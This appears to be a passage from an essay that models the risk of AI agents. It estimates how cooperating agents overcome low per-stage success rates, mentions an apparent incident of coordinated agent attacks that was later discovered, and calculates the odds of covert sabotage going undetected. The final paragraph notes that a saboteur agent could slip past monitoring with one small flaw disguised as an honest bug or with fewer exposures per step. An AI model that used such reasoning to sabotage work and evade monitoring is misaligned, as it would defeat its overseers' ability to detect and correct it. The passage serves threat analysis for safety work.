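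Sharing results helps more than repeating attempts. Suppose a project has five stages and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. An agent that starts from the beginning every time will finish the project about once in 100,000 attempts. If agents can continue from the last stage that any of them completed, the group needs about 50 single-stage attempts on average. The Hugging Face agents could therefore have succeeded even if each one failed often, and a risk estimate based on one agent working alone would have been too low.

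The incident is weaker evidence that agents can stay hidden, because the attack was discovered and investigators could reconstruct how the agents behaved. It shows that many agents working together over several days can do something none could do alone, which is far short of evading people for a year.

Long, secret sabotage is much closer to the case that pⁿ describes, because a saboteur can't take back a slip that someone has noticed. An agent with a 0.1% chance of exposing itself at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps undetected. At 0.5% per step, its chance is below 1%. If ten copies each take 1,000 steps at 0.1% per step, and exposing one exposes all of them, the chance of staying undetected falls from 37% to about one in 22,000.

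This protection has gaps. Sabotage may need only one small change, such as a flaw in a program that later systems rely on, so it may take few steps. Agents also make so many honest mistakes that people may take a deliberate one for another bug, and a slip ends the attempt only if somebody recognises it. If a more careful agent or less careful monitoring cut the chance of exposure per step from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps undetected would rise from 37% to 90%.
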